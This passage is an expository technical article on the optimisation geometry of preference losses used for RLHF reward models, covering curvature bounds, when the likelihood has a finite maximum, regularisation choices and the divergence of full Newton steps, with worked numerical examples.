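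*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) lists nine machine-learning papers published between 2017 and 2024 that nevertheless used a constant of 1, several of them citing the same 2017 paper on softmax in game theory. A constant of 1 is still a valid bound because it is above the true value, but a gradient method that uses it to set its step length takes steps half as long as it could. Nair also found one paper that claimed 1/4, which is too small to be a valid bound for softmax.

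His theorem covers every $p$-norm with $p\ge1$ (this $p$ is an exponent, not a probability). A $p$-norm measures a vector by adding up the $p$-th powers of the sizes of its entries and taking the $p$-th root. Ordinary length is the case $p=2$, and as $p$ grows without limit the norm approaches the largest entry. The proof starts from the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of the derivative matrix,

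$$p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}p_ip_j=2p_i(1-p_i)\le\tfrac12.$$

The largest such row sum is the constant for $p=\infty$ and, because the matrix is symmetric, also for $p=1$. An interpolation inequality then shows that the constant for any norm in between cannot exceed 1/2 either. Nair also proves that no smaller constant works. In a numerical example with ten options, two at reward 0 and eight at −20, a tiny change in the rewards moved the probabilities 0.49999995 times as far. He also perturbed the scores that enter softmax inside two language models, and the largest ratios he reports are 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. These measurements show that the worst case is not confined to contrived inputs.

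The constant 1/2 was already known. Böhning's sharper matrix inequality dates from 1988, and De Leeuw used $\tfrac12I$ for exactly this loss in 2008. Nair extends the bound to all the other norms and proves that the constant is the best possible in each. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the same 1/2 in the ordinary norm and 1/4 for the logistic function. It corrects earlier publications that had given 1 for both.

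### Temperature

So far the temperature $\tau$ has been 1. Let the model instead multiply every reward by a factor $b=1/\tau$ before computing probabilities, so that the loss of a comparison is $\ell(b\Delta)$. Each differentiation with respect to $\Delta$ brings out one factor of $b$:

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\,\ell(b\Delta)=b\,\ell'(b\Delta),\qquad \frac{d^2}{d\Delta^2}\,\ell(b\Delta)=b^2\,\ell''(b\Delta)\le\frac{b^2}{4}.$$

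The same two factors of $b$ appear with softmax, where the Hessian becomes $b^2(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)$ and Böhning's bound becomes $\tfrac{b^2}{2}(I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top)$. The factor $b$ squeezes the surface horizontally without changing its heights.

Raising $b$ from 1 to 2 in the nine-to-one example halves the best-fitting gap to about 1.1 and leaves the predicted probability at 0.9. The curvature at the minimum rises from 0.9 to 3.6, and the largest curvature anywhere rises from 2.5 to 10. A step length that was safe at $b=1$ may therefore be four times too long at $b=2$, even though the two models fit the choices equally well.

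For softmax with the same factor $b$, Nair gives a Lipschitz constant of $b/2$, which bounds how fast the probabilities change. The bound on the curvature of the loss is $b^2/2$ because the gradient of the loss multiplies the difference between predicted and observed choices by $b$ again. At $b=4$, Nair measured a ratio of 1.9996 in a small control task with two actions, against a theoretical limit of 2. The curvature of the corresponding choice loss can reach 8.

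## When the likelihood is flat or has no maximum

An upper bound on the curvature of the loss does not guarantee that the loss has a minimum. Whether it has one depends on the record of wins and losses. If one response has never lost, the loss keeps falling as its reward grows, so no finite set of rewards fits best. Even when a best fit exists, the loss around it can be nearly flat, so that quite different rewards fit the choices almost equally well. How flat it is depends on the size of the reward gaps.

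### A response that never loses

Suppose the first of two responses won all ten comparisons. The total loss is $10\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which is positive at every finite gap $\Delta$ and falls towards zero as the gap grows, so it has no minimum. A program that searches for one will still return a number. If it stops once the magnitude of the slope falls below $10^{-6}$, it returns a gap of about 16.1, and with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ it returns about 20.7. The stopping rule determines both figures, so neither measures how much better the first response is.

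The same thing happens in a larger score table. If an item has won every comparison, its expected number of wins is less than the observed number at any finite scores, so raising its score always lowers the loss.

The curvature of the negative log-likelihood can't be used to tell whether the likelihood has a maximum, because it does not depend on which response won. It is positive at every reward gap, but a function can curve upwards everywhere and still decrease forever, as $e^{-x}$ does.

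If one response wins every recorded comparison, that is only weak evidence that people always prefer it. A response that people prefer 90% of the time wins ten comparisons in a row with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. Assuming that people always prefer it is much stronger, because under Bradley-Terry a preference probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite reward gap. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) makes this objection to earlier theoretical constructions that assumed deterministic preferences.

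### Ford's condition

A group of items can be undefeated against all other items even if no single item is undefeated. For example, two strong items may have each beaten the other, two weak items may have each beaten the other, and the strong items may have won every match between the groups. Every item has then both won and lost. But adding the same amount to both strong items' scores leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and widens every gap between the groups in the direction of the observed results, so the loss keeps falling as that amount grows and never reaches a minimum.

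A theorem that Ford published in 1957 identifies all such cases. As Fang and colleagues restate it, a finite fit exists and is unique up to the common shift if and only if, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* credits Zermelo with the result as well, and gives an equivalent condition that every item must be connected to every other by a chain in which each item has beaten the next.

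The condition is necessary because, if no comparisons join the two groups, raising every score in one group by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the fit cannot be unique.

The condition is sufficient because it makes the total loss larger than the range of the scores. For any candidate scores, a chain of wins leads from the lowest-scoring item to the highest. If the loser's score at step $k$ is $x_k$ above the winner's, that comparison adds $\log(1+e^{x_k})$ to the loss, which is more than $x_k$. The $x_k$ add up to the range of the scores, so the total loss always exceeds that range. The loss therefore grows without bound as the scores spread out, and the minimum must lie at finite scores. The minimum is unique up to a common shift of all the scores, because the graph is connected and no other direction is flat.

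This argument also limits the range of the fitted scores. With $N$ comparisons, equal scores give a loss of $N\log2$, so the fitted range must be smaller than $N\log2$. In the nine-to-one example, the limit is 6.93 and the actual range is 2.197.

When the condition fails, part of the fit may still be meaningful. If A beats B nine times out of ten and both always beat C, the score of C diverges to minus infinity while the gap between A and B approaches $\log 9$.

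We can check Ford's condition only after collecting the comparisons, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* gives an advance bound on the probability that it will fail. With $d$ items, if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the total loss at the true rewards is at least $2\log d$, the condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt d$. For 10,000 items, an eigenvalue of about 18.4 keeps this probability to at most 2 percent. If people compare every pair equally often, it is enough that $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the largest gap between true rewards, grows more slowly than $d/\log d$, so $R$ can grow almost as fast as $\log d$.

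### One comparison per response

Data for language-model reward models almost never meet Ford's condition if we treat each response as an item. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a single comparison per prompt as the typical setting. The comparison graph then consists of isolated pairs, in each of which one response has never lost. Maximizing the likelihood drives the score gap in every pair to infinity, so the table of scores records only the labels.

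Longer rankings do not give the likelihood a maximum, because when one labeler ranks nine responses, the top response still wins all eight of its comparisons. Wins in both directions require either conflicting judgements of the same responses or a cycle.

Shared features can change the situation because they tie the gaps together. In terms of the feature differences $z_n$ (preferred minus other), the data are separable if some weight vector $v$ satisfies

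$$z_n^\top v\ge0\ \text{ for every }n,\qquad z_n^\top v>0\ \text{ for at least one }n.$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to any weights then moves no gap in the wrong direction and at least one in the right direction, so the loss can always fall further. If no such $v$ exists, moving the weights far enough in any direction that changes a gap makes some comparison arbitrarily wrong. The loss therefore grows without limit in every such direction, and a minimum exists at finite weights. This minimum is unique if the vectors $z_n$ span the feature space.

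For a score table, this is Ford's condition again. A separating $v$ assigns a number to each item so that no item has beaten one with a higher number. If we split the items at a value between the numbers of a winner and the item it beat, every win between the two groups goes to the group with the higher numbers.

Small datasets separate easily. For example, the weights $v=(1,2)$ separate three comparisons with differences $(3,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ in length and code blocks. The gaps are 3, 4 and 1, all in the right direction, so the weights have no finite best fit. Adding a fourth comparison with difference $(-2,-1)$, in which a person preferred the shorter response with less code, makes the data non-separable. This difference is the opposite of the second, so a separating $v$ would have to give both comparisons a gap of zero. Only multiples of $(1,-2)$ do that, and they give the other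 two comparisons gaps of opposite sign. Setting the gradient to zero now gives weights of about 0.14 per hundred words and 0.56 per code block.

The number of features matters as much as the labels. If an embedding has 4,096 coordinates and there are 3,000 comparisons with linearly independent differences, one can solve $z_n^\top v=1$ for all of them at once. The data are then separable whatever the labelers chose, even if they tossed coins. With few features, many comparisons and noisy labels, contradictions of the kind in the fourth comparison are common and a finite fit usually exists. (A neural network can adjust its features too, and gradient descent on separable data then keeps enlarging the gaps.)

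### How small the curvature can get

Suppose now that a finite fit exists and that no gap exceeds $R$ in size. Multiplying out the two factors in $p(1-p)$ gives

$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{(1+e^{-\Delta})(1+e^{\Delta})}=\frac{1}{2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

When $|\Delta|\le R$, each exponential in the denominator is at most $e^R$, and 2 is at most $2e^R$. The denominator is therefore at most $4e^R$, and

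$$p(1-p)\ge\tfrac14e^{-R}.$$

The bound is exact at $R=0$. When the gap $R$ is large, the true value is about four times the bound, so both decay exponentially at the same rate.

Applying the inequality to each comparison in a score table puts the Hessian between two multiples of the same Laplacian:

$$\tfrac14e^{-R}L\preceq H\preceq\tfrac14L.$$

The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is $e^R$. A Newton step divides the slope by the curvature, so this ratio also affects how inaccurate the step can be. The same inequalities hold for linear rewards, with $\sum_n z_nz_n^\top$ in place of $L$.

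The softmax choice model has a matching lower bound. If the rewards of $K$ options lie within a range $R$, no option has a probability below $e^{-R}/K$. Replacing every probability by the smallest one, and then the weighted mean by the plain mean, can only reduce the variance that gives the Hessian's quadratic form, so

$$\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\succeq\frac{e^{-R}}{K}\Big(I-\frac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big).$$

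Only the factor in front differs from Böhning's upper bound, which has 1/2 there.

### Kappa and the price of a large gap

Papers on learning from human feedback usually express the same difficulty through a constant $\kappa$, the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic function over the gaps that can occur. For gaps up to $R$,

$$\kappa=\frac1{\sigma'(R)}=e^R+2+e^{-R}.$$

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rewards between −5 and 5. The largest gap is then 10, and $\kappa$ exceeds 22,028.

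A small error in a preference probability produces an error roughly $1/\sigma'(\Delta)$ times as large in the reward gap, and $\kappa$ is the largest value this factor can take. Near a gap of zero, an error of 0.00001 in the probability moves the gap by 0.00004. At a gap of 10, the same error moves it by about 0.2. The probability at that gap is 0.9999546, so overestimating it by less than 0.00005 would be enough to bring the estimate to 1 and make the gap infinite.

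For a single pair, the variance of the fitted gap after $m$ comparisons is approximately $1/(m\,p(1-p))$, which determines how many comparisons an accurate estimate requires.

| True gap | $\kappa$ if this is the largest gap | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 150 | 602 |
| 10 | 22,028 | about 88,100 |

At a gap of 10, the weaker response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and nearly all the information about the size of the gap comes from those rare wins.

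*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for linear rewards that depends on $\kappa$. Its method repeatedly chooses the prompt and pair of responses whose reward gap is currently most uncertain, using the inverse of the Hessian to measure uncertainty. $\kappa$ enters the guarantee because the proof replaces that Hessian with its lower bound, the covariance of feature differences divided by $\kappa$. After $T$ comparisons, the bound on the reward lost at the worst prompt grows with $\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, so if $\kappa$ is 100 times larger, keeping the same guarantee takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons.

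An earlier bound had the full factor $\kappa$. Das and colleagues believe that $\sqrt\kappa$ is unavoidable when performance is measured in rewards instead of preference probabilities, but they do not prove a matching lower bound. Their experiments provide little evidence about curvature, because the practical version of the algorithm leaves out the weights $p(1-p)$ and uses plain feature differences. On film reviews labelled by a sentiment classifier, training on 5 percent of the comparisons, chosen by this version, gave a more accurate reward model than training on 40 percent chosen at random.

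### Comparing closer responses

The exponential factor comes from comparing responses of very different quality. Suppose three responses have rewards 10, 8 and 0. The third beats the first once in 22,027 comparisons and the second once in 2,982, so telling the first two apart by comparing each with the third requires distinguishing between those two rates. When the first two are compared directly, the first wins 88 percent of the time, so a few dozen comparisons are enough to tell them apart.

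Two papers from 2025 turn this observation into guarantees. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume that true rewards span at most $R_{\max}$. Existing analyses bound the error in preference probabilities and then divide by the slope of the logistic function, which introduces a factor of $\exp(R_{\max})$. Chen and colleagues argue that this factor reflects a real weakness of the algorithms, since an improving model soon beats a fixed, weak opponent almost every time and learns little from further wins.

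Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent at intervals:

1. Prompts receive one response from the model in training and one from a fixed sampler, and a judge picks the better.
2. Training rewards the model for a high predicted chance of beating the sampler, which encourages it to explore.
3. At the end of the interval the trained model becomes the new sampler, and the process repeats about $R_{\max}$ times.

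A model that almost always wins, even against a poor sampler, must have a reward higher by at least a constant, so each interval makes progress. Once the sampler is good enough that no other response exceeds its reward by more than 1, a model's shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in preference probability. The number of comparisons needed for an error $\varepsilon$ then grows as $R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors and the number of features, and no longer exponentially in $R_{\max}$.

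The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards, a set of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, and preference probabilities that are linear in fixed features of the prompt and the two responses. An appendix relaxes the linearity assumption. Ignoring constants, the seventh power $R^7$ is larger than the exponential $e^R$ for every $R$ from about 1.2 to about 21.5. At $R=10$, the values are ten million and about 22,000. The result shows that exponential growth isn't inevitable, but it doesn't establish that the new method needs fewer comparisons at moderate gaps.

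Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a learned preference model as judge. After three rounds, SE-POPO won 73.3 percent of comparisons with the starting model on held-out prompts, against 72.4 percent for a standard method without deliberate exploration. This improvement is much smaller than the contrast between polynomial and exponential bounds might suggest.

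Kayal and colleagues remove $\kappa$ by eliminating options. Their algorithm, MR-LPF, works in rounds and compares the pairs with the most uncertain estimates in each round. At the end of a round, it discards every option that, with high confidence, has a less than even chance of beating some surviving option. The remaining options become closer to equal, so later comparisons have gaps near zero, where the inverse slope is close to 4. After the first round, the theorem uses an inverse slope of 6, which corresponds to gaps of at most about 1.3.

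An earlier bound on total regret contained $\kappa^2$, which is about 485 million at a gap of 10, but the leading term of the new bound contains no $\kappa$. The guarantee requires a known bound on the complexity of the reward function and more than some fixed number of comparisons. $\kappa$ also still appears in the confidence intervals of the first round. Regret here is measured in preference probabilities, and converting it to rewards brings back constants that depend on the logistic function.

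Both methods require choosing new comparisons. If the dataset is fixed, the only options are to change the loss or restrict the rewards.

### Ridge penalties and priors

A ridge penalty adds $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_i r_i^2$ to the loss of a score table, with $\lambda>0$. The total then grows without limit in every direction, so a finite minimum exists whatever the results were. The Hessian becomes $H+\lambda I$, so the curvature is at least $\lambda$ in every direction. The penalty also fixes the common shift by making the rewards sum to zero at the minimum.

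For a ten-to-nil pair the best rewards are $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$, so the penalty equals $\lambda\Delta^2/4$. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

$$\frac{\lambda\Delta}{2}=10\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))=\frac{10}{1+e^\Delta}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ this becomes $\Delta(1+e^\Delta)=20$, so $\Delta\approx2.13$. The penalty makes the infinite gap finite, and the model now predicts that the first response wins 89 percent of the time. It also changes the fit in the nine-to-one example, which was already finite.

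| $\lambda$ | Ten-to-nil: gap | Probability | Nine-to-one: gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.894 | 1.54 | 0.823 |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 0.980 | 2.09 | 0.890 |
| 0.01 | 5.83 | 0.997 | 2.19 | 0.899 |
| 0 | none | – | 2.197 | 0.900 |

A strong penalty distorts well-supported gaps, while a weak one leaves the one-sided gap almost entirely dependent on $\lambda$. With linear rewards, the result also depends on the units of the features. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words makes the weight on length 100 times smaller and its penalty 10,000 times smaller, so the same $\lambda$ hardly restrains it.

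The ridge fit is the most probable set of rewards under independent normal priors with variance $1/\lambda$. Other priors add imaginary comparisons to the data. For example, adding one win for each side changes a record of ten wins to none into eleven to one, so the fitted gap becomes $\log 11\approx2.40$. Unlike a ridge penalty, these comparisons add curvature that shrinks as the gap grows. In larger tables, priors also affect how quickly iterative methods converge.

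Hong and colleagues apply a related idea to neural reward models. Their network predicts a Beta distribution over the preference probability of a pair, with mean $\mu$ and a concentration that expresses confidence. The loss includes a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for departing from a Beta prior with parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$. They prove that the loss for one observed preference has a unique minimum, at

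$$\mu=\frac{\alpha_0+1/\lambda}{\alpha_0+\beta_0+1/\lambda}.$$

With a uniform prior ($\alpha_0=\beta_0=1$) and $\lambda=1$, the best mean is 2/3 and the reward gap is $\log 2\approx0.69$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the gap is $\log 11\approx2.40$. The theorem treats the mean and the concentration as free parameters for each pair, so it doesn't describe what a network with shared weights converges to.

Neither remedy adds information. If each response appears in one comparison, a ridge penalty with $\lambda=1$ makes the fit finite and unique, with a reward of 0.34 for every winner and −0.34 for every loser. These rewards only record which response won each comparison.

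### Bounded rewards

Instead of adding a penalty, one can restrict the search to rewards between $-B$ and $B$, or to weight vectors no longer than some limit. A continuous loss always has a minimum on such a region, and the curvature bound holds there, with $R=2B$ for a score table. Statistical theory often assumes such a bound, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* objects that a suitable $B$ is rarely known in advance.

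When rewards are restricted to $[-B, B]$, one-sided data put the fit on the boundary. The reward gap is exactly $2B$ whether one response wins all ten comparisons or wins the only one. A ridge penalty at least distinguishes these cases, giving gaps of 2.13 and 0.67 respectively at $\lambda=1$.

Das and colleagues construct a case in which the limit produces a confident mistake. Each of $N$ prompts has two responses, and each response has two features. The better response's features minus the other's equal $(1,0)$ for all prompts but one, and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ for the remaining prompt. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$, which give the better response an advantage of $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

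If random sampling misses the odd prompt and every label favours the better response, the data give no information about the second weight. The best fit with norm at most $\alpha$ is $(\alpha,0)$, which predicts a gap of $-\alpha/2$ on the odd prompt. With $N=10{,}000$, 100 comparisons and $\alpha\approx18.4$, both conditions hold with probability at least 98 percent. The reward model then scores the wrong response to the odd prompt 9.2 higher than the right one, when it should score it 9.2 lower.

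A ridge penalty would also set the second weight to zero and get the sign wrong. The example is extreme because the model is judged by its worst prompt and only one prompt in 10,000 goes wrong. But it illustrates that when a fit is made finite, the penalty or the limit can determine the weights in directions missing from the data.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* studies the unrestricted fit without assuming a known range. It measures errors with the function $h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}(x)(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1)$, whose square grows quadratically near zero and linearly far away. The expected increase in loss has a lower bound in terms of $h$ even where a quadratic lower bound fails. The resulting error bounds don't require a fixed $B$, but they give large errors less weight.

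### Losses with constant curvature

The remaining option is to replace the logistic loss. For a gap $\Delta$ in favour of the preferred response, the squared loss $(\Delta-1)^2$ has a second derivative of 2 everywhere. In a score table, its Hessian is $2L$ regardless of the scores, and a finite minimum always exists. If one response wins all ten comparisons in a pair, the fitted gap is 1.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) compares the two losses for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. These methods replace the reward with the logarithm of the model's probability for a response, usually relative to a reference model. With a reference model, the logistic loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO) and the squared loss gives IPO. The paper's bound on the distance between the trained model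 and the best attainable one grows as the curvature of the loss shrinks. The curvature is constant for the squared loss but decays exponentially in the largest gap for the logistic loss. The bound assumes that the data cover the best model's responses well and that the class of models is rich enough for the loss used.

In the experiment, a 770-million-parameter T5 model learned to summarise online posts, and a larger language model judged the summaries. Both logistic versions improved until about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed. The squared-loss versions improved at a similar rate and stayed stable. At the end of training, the average gap was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and the measured curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0, respectively.

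These curvatures are calculated with respect to the gap multiplied by a scale factor $\beta$, which was 0.1 for the logistic loss. This is consistent with the slope of the logistic function at 7.3, which is 0.00066. Per unit of the original gap, the logistic curvature is 100 times smaller, because curvature scales with $\beta^2$. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the collapse came from the sharp fall in the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. The result fits their theory, but it comes from one task and one model size, and a reward model trained separately might behave differently.

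Fitting with the squared loss means abandoning the Bradley-Terry probability model. The reward gap that minimizes the expected loss for a pair with preference probability $p$ is $2p-1$, so probabilities must be linear in reward gaps. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each nine times out of ten. Each gap is 0.8, so the gap between A and C is 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1.3. Under Bradley-Terry, each gap is $\log 9$, and their sum corresponds to a probability of 0.988. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the squared loss implies a less realistic model of preferences.

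The squared loss also penalises correct predictions when the gap is too large. A gap of 3 in the right direction has a loss of 4, the same as a gap of 1 in the wrong direction. This prevents the gaps from growing without bound, but it also compresses differences that really are large.

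## Newton's method: why it is fast, and why full steps can diverge

Newton's method computes each step by dividing the slope of the loss by its curvature. Close to the best fit, it converges in a handful of steps. Where the loss is nearly flat, the curvature is close to zero, so the step can be enormous even when the loss is convex and has a single finite minimum.

### The full step is a weighted regression

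Around the current weights $\theta$, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, the second-order Taylor approximation of the loss is

$$L(\theta+h)\approx L(\theta)+g^\top h+\tfrac12h^\top Hh.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $h=-H^{-1}g$, the full Newton step. For a linear reward with feature differences $z_n$ (preferred minus other), let $p_n=\sigma(z_n^\top\theta)$ be the probability that the model gives to the choice people made. The gradient is $-\sum_n(1-p_n)z_n$, so with $w_n=p_n(1-p_n)$ the step leads to

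$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\Big(\sum_nw_nz_nz_n^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_n(1-p_n)z_n.$$

Since $\theta$ itself equals $\big(\sum w_nz_nz_n^\top\big)^{-1}\sum w_nz_n(z_n^\top\theta)$, the two terms combine into

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\Big(\sum_nw_nz_nz_n^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_nw_nu_nz_n,\qquad u_n=z_n^\top\theta+\frac1{p_n}.$$

This solves a weighted least-squares problem in which comparison $n$ has target gap $u_n$ and weight $w_n$. Each step recomputes the targets and weights and solves the regression again, which is why statisticians call the method iteratively reweighted least squares.

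When all weights are zero, every target gap is 2 and every comparison has weight 1/4. A comparison that the model gets badly wrong, with a gap of −3, has a target of about 18 and a weight of 0.045. If the dataset also has comparisons with larger weights, the small weight limits how much this target affects the step. But if all the comparisons that bear on some direction are this badly wrong, no others limit the step in that direction.

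For the four comparisons of length and code blocks used earlier, the best fit is at about 0.14 and 0.56. Starting from zero, one full Newton step gives 0.133 and 0.533, and a second gives 0.140 and 0.559.

Changing a feature's units changes the path of gradient descent, but not the reward gaps that Newton's method produces at each step. If a score table's comparison graph is connected, fixing one item's score at zero makes the Hessian invertible.

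In the nine-to-one example the full step from a gap $\Delta$ leads to

$$\Delta+\frac{9-10\,\sigma(\Delta)}{10\,\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))}.$$

| Step | Gap | Distance from $\log 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.197 |
| 1 | 1.600 | 0.597 |
| 2 | 2.086 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 2.193 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 2.197 | 0.000009 |

Near the minimum, one Newton step changes an error $e$ to about $\tfrac12(L'''/L'')e^2$, by Taylor expansion. Here $L'''/L'' = 1-2p = -0.8$, so the new error is about $-0.4e^2$. The number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step, which is called quadratic convergence.

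### An even pair that diverges

Now suppose people compared two responses twice and each won once. The best-fitting gap is obviously zero. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-x})+\log(1+e^{x})$, with slope $\tanh(x/2)$ and curvature $\tfrac12/\cosh^2(x/2)$. Their ratio is $2\sinh(x/2)\cosh(x/2)=\sinh x$, so the full Newton step leads from $x$ to

$$x-\sinh x.$$

Starting from a gap of 1, full Newton steps give gaps of −0.175, 0.0009 and about $-10^{-10}$. Starting from a gap of 3, they give −7.02, 551 and about $-10^{239}$. In the second case, the loss rises from 3.1 to 7.0 to 551 over the first two steps, while its minimum is 1.39.

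Because $\sinh x$ exceeds $x$ for every positive $x$, every step crosses zero, and convergence depends on whether the step lands closer to zero than it started. The boundary is where $\sinh x=2x$, at about 2.18. If the method starts exactly there, it alternates between 2.18 and −2.18 forever. A gap of 2.18 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.90, so the method fails on an even pair if the initial guess gives the first response slightly more than a 90% chance of winning.

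Full steps can also diverge in the nine-to-one example. From a start at −1, the first step lands at 2.21, almost at the answer. From −2, the first two steps land at 5.4 and −16.7, after which the gaps grow in magnitude without limit.

### Overshooting, seen as an area

The quadratic approximation uses the curvature of the loss at the current point. For the even pair, the curvature is 0.090 at a gap of 3, but it rises to 0.5 at the minimum and averages 0.302 in between. The approximation's curvature is therefore too low by a factor of 3.3, so the step of 10 is 3.3 times as long as it should be.

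Böhning and Lindsay (1988), in *Monotonicity of Quadratic-Approximation Algorithms*, describe this geometrically. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the slope at the current point equals the area under the curvature between the two points. Newton's method replaces this region with a rectangle of equal area whose height is the curvature at the current point and whose width is the step. If the curvature is lower at the current point than on the way to the minimum, the rectangle is too wide and the step overshoots. In the example, the rectangle has an area of 0.905 and a height of 0.090. If the curvature is higher at the current point than anywhere on the way, the rectangle is too narrow and the step stops short of the minimum, which is safe.

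Their counterexample, written as a loss to minimise, is $|x|-\log(1+|x|)$. It is strictly convex and twice continuously differentiable, with its only minimum at zero. Its curvature is $1/(1+|x|)^2$, and a full Newton step takes $x$ to $-x|x|$. The iterates converge to zero if they start strictly between −1 and 1, alternate between 1 and −1 if they start at either, and diverge if they start further out. For example, 2 leads to −4, then 16, then −256. Full Newton steps can therefore diverge even when the loss is smooth and strictly convex.

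An overshoot can also correct itself. For a mixture of two known densities with an unknown proportion, Böhning and Lindsay prove that Newton's method steps past the solution at most once, though that one step may be arbitrarily bad. The curvature in that problem grows towards the ends of the range. The curvature of the pairwise loss instead shrinks in both directions, so a step that goes far enough past the minimum lands where the curvature is even smaller than at its starting point.

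### Starting at zero

With a single weight, Newton's method can safely start from zero. The gap in every comparison is proportional to the weight, so each comparison's curvature is highest at zero and the total curvature falls in both directions. Between zero and the minimum, the curvature at the current point is higher than anywhere ahead, so every rectangle is too narrow and the steps approach the minimum from one side, as they did in the nine-to-one run.

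Böhning and Lindsay note that this argument does not extend easily to several weights. It still holds for the first step from zero, where the Hessian equals its upper bound, because a step computed with that bound is certain to lower the loss. Later steps towards the best fit can enlarge some gaps and shrink others, and where gaps shrink, the curvature rises along the step.

The method diverges on a constructed dataset when it starts from zero. The dataset's features are length in hundreds of words and number of code blocks.

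- In 512 comparisons one response was 100 words longer and had the same amount of code. People preferred it 384 times.
- In 8 comparisons one response was 800 words longer and had one more code block. People preferred it every time.
- In 2 comparisons of equally long responses one had two more code blocks. It won once and lost once.

The data are not separable, and the best fit gives a weight of about 1.10 to length and almost exactly zero to code. Full Newton steps from zero behave as follows.

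| Step | Length weight | Code weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 361.8 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −2.00 | 298.3 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.33 | 297.0 |
| 3 | 1.10 | −1,397 | about 14,200 |

In the first regression, every won comparison has a target gap of 2. The length weight alone would give the eight lopsided comparisons a gap of 6, so the regression makes the code weight negative to reduce those gaps. All the comparisons involving code then have gaps of 4 or −4, where the curvature is 7 percent of its maximum, so the next step in the code weight overshoots. The step after that starts where the curvature is even smaller. By then the curvature in the code direction is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent, and the computation breaks down.

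Starting from nonzero weights is riskier than starting from zero. Böhning and Lindsay fitted a constant and one slope to data on how households responded to price reductions. From zero, Newton's method took three steps to reach −2.1855 and 0.1087, accurate to four digits. From 0.15 and 0.15, it went to 5.067 and −0.812, and then to roughly seven billion and sixty million. For a price reduction of 20 units, the weights of 0.15 imply log odds of 3.15, while the best fit gives about −0.01. The risk depends on how far the starting gaps are from their fitted values, and when features are large, even small weights can put the gaps far off.

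### How quickly the curvature can change

A guarantee requires some limit on how much the curvature varies along a step. Differentiating $p(1-p)$ with respect to the gap gives

$$\ell'''(\Delta)=p(1-p)(1-2p),$$

and $1-2p$ lies between −1 and 1, so the third derivative never exceeds the second in size. Dividing by $\ell''$ shows that the logarithm of the curvature has slope $1-2p$. If the gap moves by $d$, the logarithm therefore changes by at most $d$, and the curvature by at most a factor of $e^d$. For large gaps this is nearly exact: between gaps of 5 and 10 the curvature falls by a factor of 146, and $e^5$ is 148.

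Adding up comparisons preserves the inequality. For a linear reward, if the weights move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and no comparison's gap changes by more than $d$, then

$$e^{-d}H(\theta)\preceq H(\theta')\preceq e^{d}H(\theta).$$

*Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2018; first published in 2010) proves this with $d=R\|v\|$, where $R$ is the length of the longest feature vector and $v$ is the change in the weights. No gap can move by more than this $d$. It is easy to compute, but unlike the gaps, it depends on the units of the features.

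The same holds for the softmax choice model. Its curvature in a direction is a variance, and the derivative of that variance is at most the variance times the largest change in the reward gap between any two options. So $d$ is again the most that any reward gap changes.

A function is called self-concordant if its third derivative is bounded in terms of its second. Yurii Nesterov and Arkadii Nemirovskii introduced the concept in the early 1990s with the condition $|g'''|\le2(g'')^{3/2}$ along every line. The pairwise loss violates this condition. At a gap of 10, its second and third derivatives are both about 0.000045 in magnitude, but the condition allows a third derivative of at most about 0.0000006. Later authors call the weaker property $|g'''|\le M g''$ generalized self-concordance.

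### When a full step is safe, and how far to shorten it otherwise

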